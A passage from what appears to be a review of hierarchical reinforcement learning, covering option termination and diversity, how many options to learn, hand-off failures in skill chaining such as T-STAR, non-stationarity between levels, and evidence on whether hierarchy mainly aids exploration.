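Kamat and Precup instead reward options for behaving differently from one another, by training the agent on a weighted average of the task reward and a diversity bonus. Options become more likely to stop where they differ more than average and less likely to stop elsewhere. Suppose they differ by 0.2 in each of two corridor cells and by 0.8 at a junction. The average is 0.4, so they become less likely to stop in the corridor and more likely to stop at the junction.

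Training with a diversity bonus kept both options in use on the simulated robots. When the goal moved in the four rooms, the agent recovered almost 70 steps faster than option-critic, averaged over 300 runs. But on the robots it learned more slowly at first, because it had to train both options instead of one. The bonus is not a difference of potentials, so it can change which policy is optimal.

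Another approach removes the task's values from the termination rule. *The Termination Critic* does this by rewarding predictable endings, which requires a learned model of where each option ends. An option that never stops could satisfy this objective trivially. This did not happen in the experiments, but the paper leaves open how to rule it out in general. *Learning Diverse Options via InfoMax Termination Critic* (2020) aims for diversity instead. It needs only an estimate of which option was running, given where it started and ended, which in many environments is easier to learn than a model of where options end.

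Finally, the designer can fix how long each option lasts. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) let the higher level choose every ten steps, so there was no termination function to collapse. However, options can then no longer stop when they reach their sub-goals. If a doorway is seven steps away, a ten-step option runs for three more steps after reaching it, and a slower robot may not reach it before the option ends.

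### How many options?

Option-critic requires someone to choose the number of options in advance. Liu and Jing traced its best-known result, that more options help, to a defect in how each option learns. The original settings multiply every advantage by 250 before it affects the policy. With four actions, an advantage of 0.008 raises an action's probability from 0.25 to over 0.7. Value estimates are nearly arbitrary early in training, so an option often settles on a bad action and then almost never tries another, a failure Liu and Jing call *policy necrosis*.

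The table gives their results for one version of the four rooms, averaged over 350 runs.

| | One option | Two | Four | Eight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| States where a typical option is stuck on a wrong action | 59% | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| States where every option is stuck | 59% | 37% | 16% | 4% |
| States where the agent picks a stuck option although a good one is available | 0% | 18% | 33% | 43% |
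| Expected steps to the goal | 960 | 876 | 509 | 221 |

Having more options raised the chance that at least one worked in any given state, but the individual options did not improve. This makes reuse harder, because an option taken from such a set would still fail in most states.

Making the agent act at random 10% of the time during training undid much of the damage. In another comparison, where options stopped after every step, an agent with eight options needed 122.5 steps to reach the goal without this exploration and 85 with it. Adding options made the exploring agent worse, as it needed only 36.5 steps with one option. With eight, the same amount of training had to cover eight policies, and the agent also had to learn which one to choose.

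These results also weaken the evidence from option-critic's moved-goal test. Bacon and colleagues gave their ordinary actor-critic agent the same extreme temperature setting that causes options to get stuck, so that agent may have been slow to recover because of the setting, not because it lacked options. Liu and Jing did not move the goal, so this explanation remains untested.

Other studies give no general rule for how many options to learn. In Pinball, Bacon and colleagues found near-optimal solutions within 40 episodes with two, three or four options. Kamat and Precup's method needed more data as they added options, and OptionGAN's hopper learned faster when two of its four options dropped out. Inferring the number from demonstrations doesn't necessarily solve the problem, since Ranchod's method found up to nearly five times the true number of skills.

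### When one skill ends where the next can't start

A robot may attach one leg to a table but knock the other legs out of reach. It earns the full reward for the first sub-goal, but the next skill fails because it was never trained with the parts in those positions. *LodeStar* (2025) calls this a "hand-off" failure. It differs from misjudging an exit's value, because the exit may be good for a more capable next skill.

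One remedy is to train each skill from the states where the previous one ends. *Adversarial Skill Chaining for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Terminal State Regularization* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2021) explains why this gets harder along a chain. A skill that starts from more varied states usually ends in more varied states too, so each skill has to handle more situations than the one before it.

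Their method, T-STAR, also restricts where each skill ends. It first trains the skills separately, each on a mixture of a task reward and an imitation reward learned from demonstrations with GAIL. A second classifier then learns to recognise states from which the next skill succeeds. During fine-tuning, the reward for skill i becomes

Rᵢ = λ₁ × task reward + λ₂ × imitation reward + λ₃ × hand-off bonus

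The bonus applies only at the end of the skill and is larger if the classifier scores the final state as a good start for the next skill. The λs weight the three parts.

In simulated furniture assembly, T-STAR succeeded 56% of the time on a chair and 87% on a table, compared with 0% and 59% for a method that only widened the range of starting states. But T-STAR's bonus, like SCALAR's credit for later rewards, depends on which skill comes next, so a task that used the skills in a different order would need new classifiers and more fine-tuning.

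Large robot models have the same problem. *Long-VLA* (2025) tested models that take images and instructions as input and produce actions. The models succeeded less often on individual sub-tasks when they performed them in sequence than when they started each one from a familiar state, even with interference from earlier tasks removed.

Training on separate skills can make a robot less sensitive to its starting position. In *ManiUnit* (2026), a policy trained on skills succeeded in 78.7% of 75 sub-task trials, compared with 49.3% for a policy trained on whole tasks. The gap was largest when the researchers altered the robot's starting joint positions (76% versus 32%). These trials tested sub-tasks one at a time, so they did not include changes a previous skill might make to the objects.

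Some hand-offs between skills cause few failures. *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (2026) chained three skills for picking up and lifting an object. Their success rates within the chain were 95.6%, 91.2% and 98.5%, which multiply to about 86% overall. Each rate was within three percentage points of the skill's average when tested alone, so most failures came from the skills themselves. Even with perfect hand-offs, a chain of ten skills that each succeed 95% of the time would succeed only about 60% of the time.

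### When both levels learn at once

The policy over options learns what each option is worth, but that value changes as the option trains. Suppose reaching a doorway is worth 10 and an option succeeds nine times out of ten, so the agent values the option at about 9. If an update makes the option succeed only half the time, its value drops to 5, but the agent's stored experience still supports the old estimate. Changes in the policy over options also alter where the options start, which creates a similar problem for training them. In their overview of the field, Klissarov and colleagues list this non-stationarity among the main challenges.

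Bacon and colleagues deal with it by updating the values faster than the options, so that the values can keep up. *The Termination Critic* makes the stronger assumption that an option's starting states do not depend on its termination function. This is true if the policy over options is fixed, but not generally if it is still learning. In practice, the algorithm converged reliably without special precautions.

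Adversarial reward learning adds another source of instability. In OptionGAN, oIRL and MH-AIRL, the discriminators change along with both levels of the policy, so an option may be trained on a reward that is still changing. T-STAR reduces this instability by training the skills separately before fine-tuning them together.

Freezing the options in a new task keeps them stable while the new policy over options learns when to use them, but it also stops them from adapting. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a door-opening skill that fails on a stuck door because the robot needs an unusual push-and-jiggle motion. A practical compromise might be to freeze the options while the new policy learns, then fine-tune only those that keep failing.

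### Is the hierarchy what helps?

Nachum and colleagues tested this directly on four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot walked through a maze or pushed blocks. Their main hierarchical agent, HIRO, picked a nearby position every ten steps, and its lower level received a hand-written sub-goal reward for getting closer to that position. Ordinary agents made almost no progress on these tasks.

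The researchers then trained an ordinary "shadow" agent alongside HIRO, drawing 30% of its training data from HIRO's experience and the rest from its own. The shadow agent did about as well as HIRO on three tasks and slightly worse on the fourth, provided that it learned from rewards summed over several steps. Those multi-step rewards were not enough without HIRO's data. These results suggest that making decisions through sub-goals is not essential for learning these tasks.

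Next, Nachum and colleagues gave ordinary agents two ways to explore without a hierarchy. One agent alternated between a policy for the task and a policy for reaching random positions. The other switched at random among five policies, all trained on the task reward. Each agent matched HIRO on three of the four tasks. In both cases, keeping the same policy for several steps usually worked better than switching at every step. They concluded that most of the benefit of hierarchy came from exploration. A sub-goal reward could therefore still help an agent collect useful experience, even if a single policy ends up doing the task.

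They report that Jong, Hester and Stone reached a similar conclusion in 2008. In that study, options helped exploration only when the researchers designed them with a lot of knowledge of the task. Storing and reusing past experience explained most of the other gains.

Learned options can also be a handicap. When Kamat and Precup raised a hurdle in front of a simulated runner, PPO recovered faster than option-critic. In Harb and colleagues' comparison, an ordinary agent scored 6,723 on Asterix and 28,766 on Hero, far above the 1,950 and 2,625 for options without a deliberation cost. (The games started differently for the two agents, so the scores are not strictly comparable.)

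In their overview, Klissarov and colleagues count better exploration as one of the main benefits of hierarchy, so Nachum and colleagues' finding supports part of their case. They accept that options that don't suit the task can slow learning or rule out the best policy. In their view, a hierarchical agent typically gives up some performance to learn from less data, and hierarchy is most promising where tasks share sub-tasks. Nachum and colleagues did not test transfer, where they note hierarchy may be more useful.

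The pick-and-lift experiment fits this view. The chain of skills needed about 195,000 training steps, compared with 292,000 for a single policy, but its final success rate was lower (86% versus 91%). The chain was more consistent, however. Its worst run succeeded 67% of the time, whereas one of the 15 single-policy runs never succeeded. This comparison again used only one task.

Yu and Lengyel's moved-goal experiment is better evidence of a benefit beyond exploration, because all their agents could explore with the same options. However, that benefit came from how the agents represented states, not from a learned sub-goal reward.

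A transfer test could help to separate these explanations by including a shadow agent, which is an ordinary agent trained partly on experience collected by the agent with the old options. In the MH-AIRL mazes, for example, if the shadow agent learned the new mazes as well as the agent with the options, the options would have helped mainly by finding the goals, and any other good exploration method might do the same.
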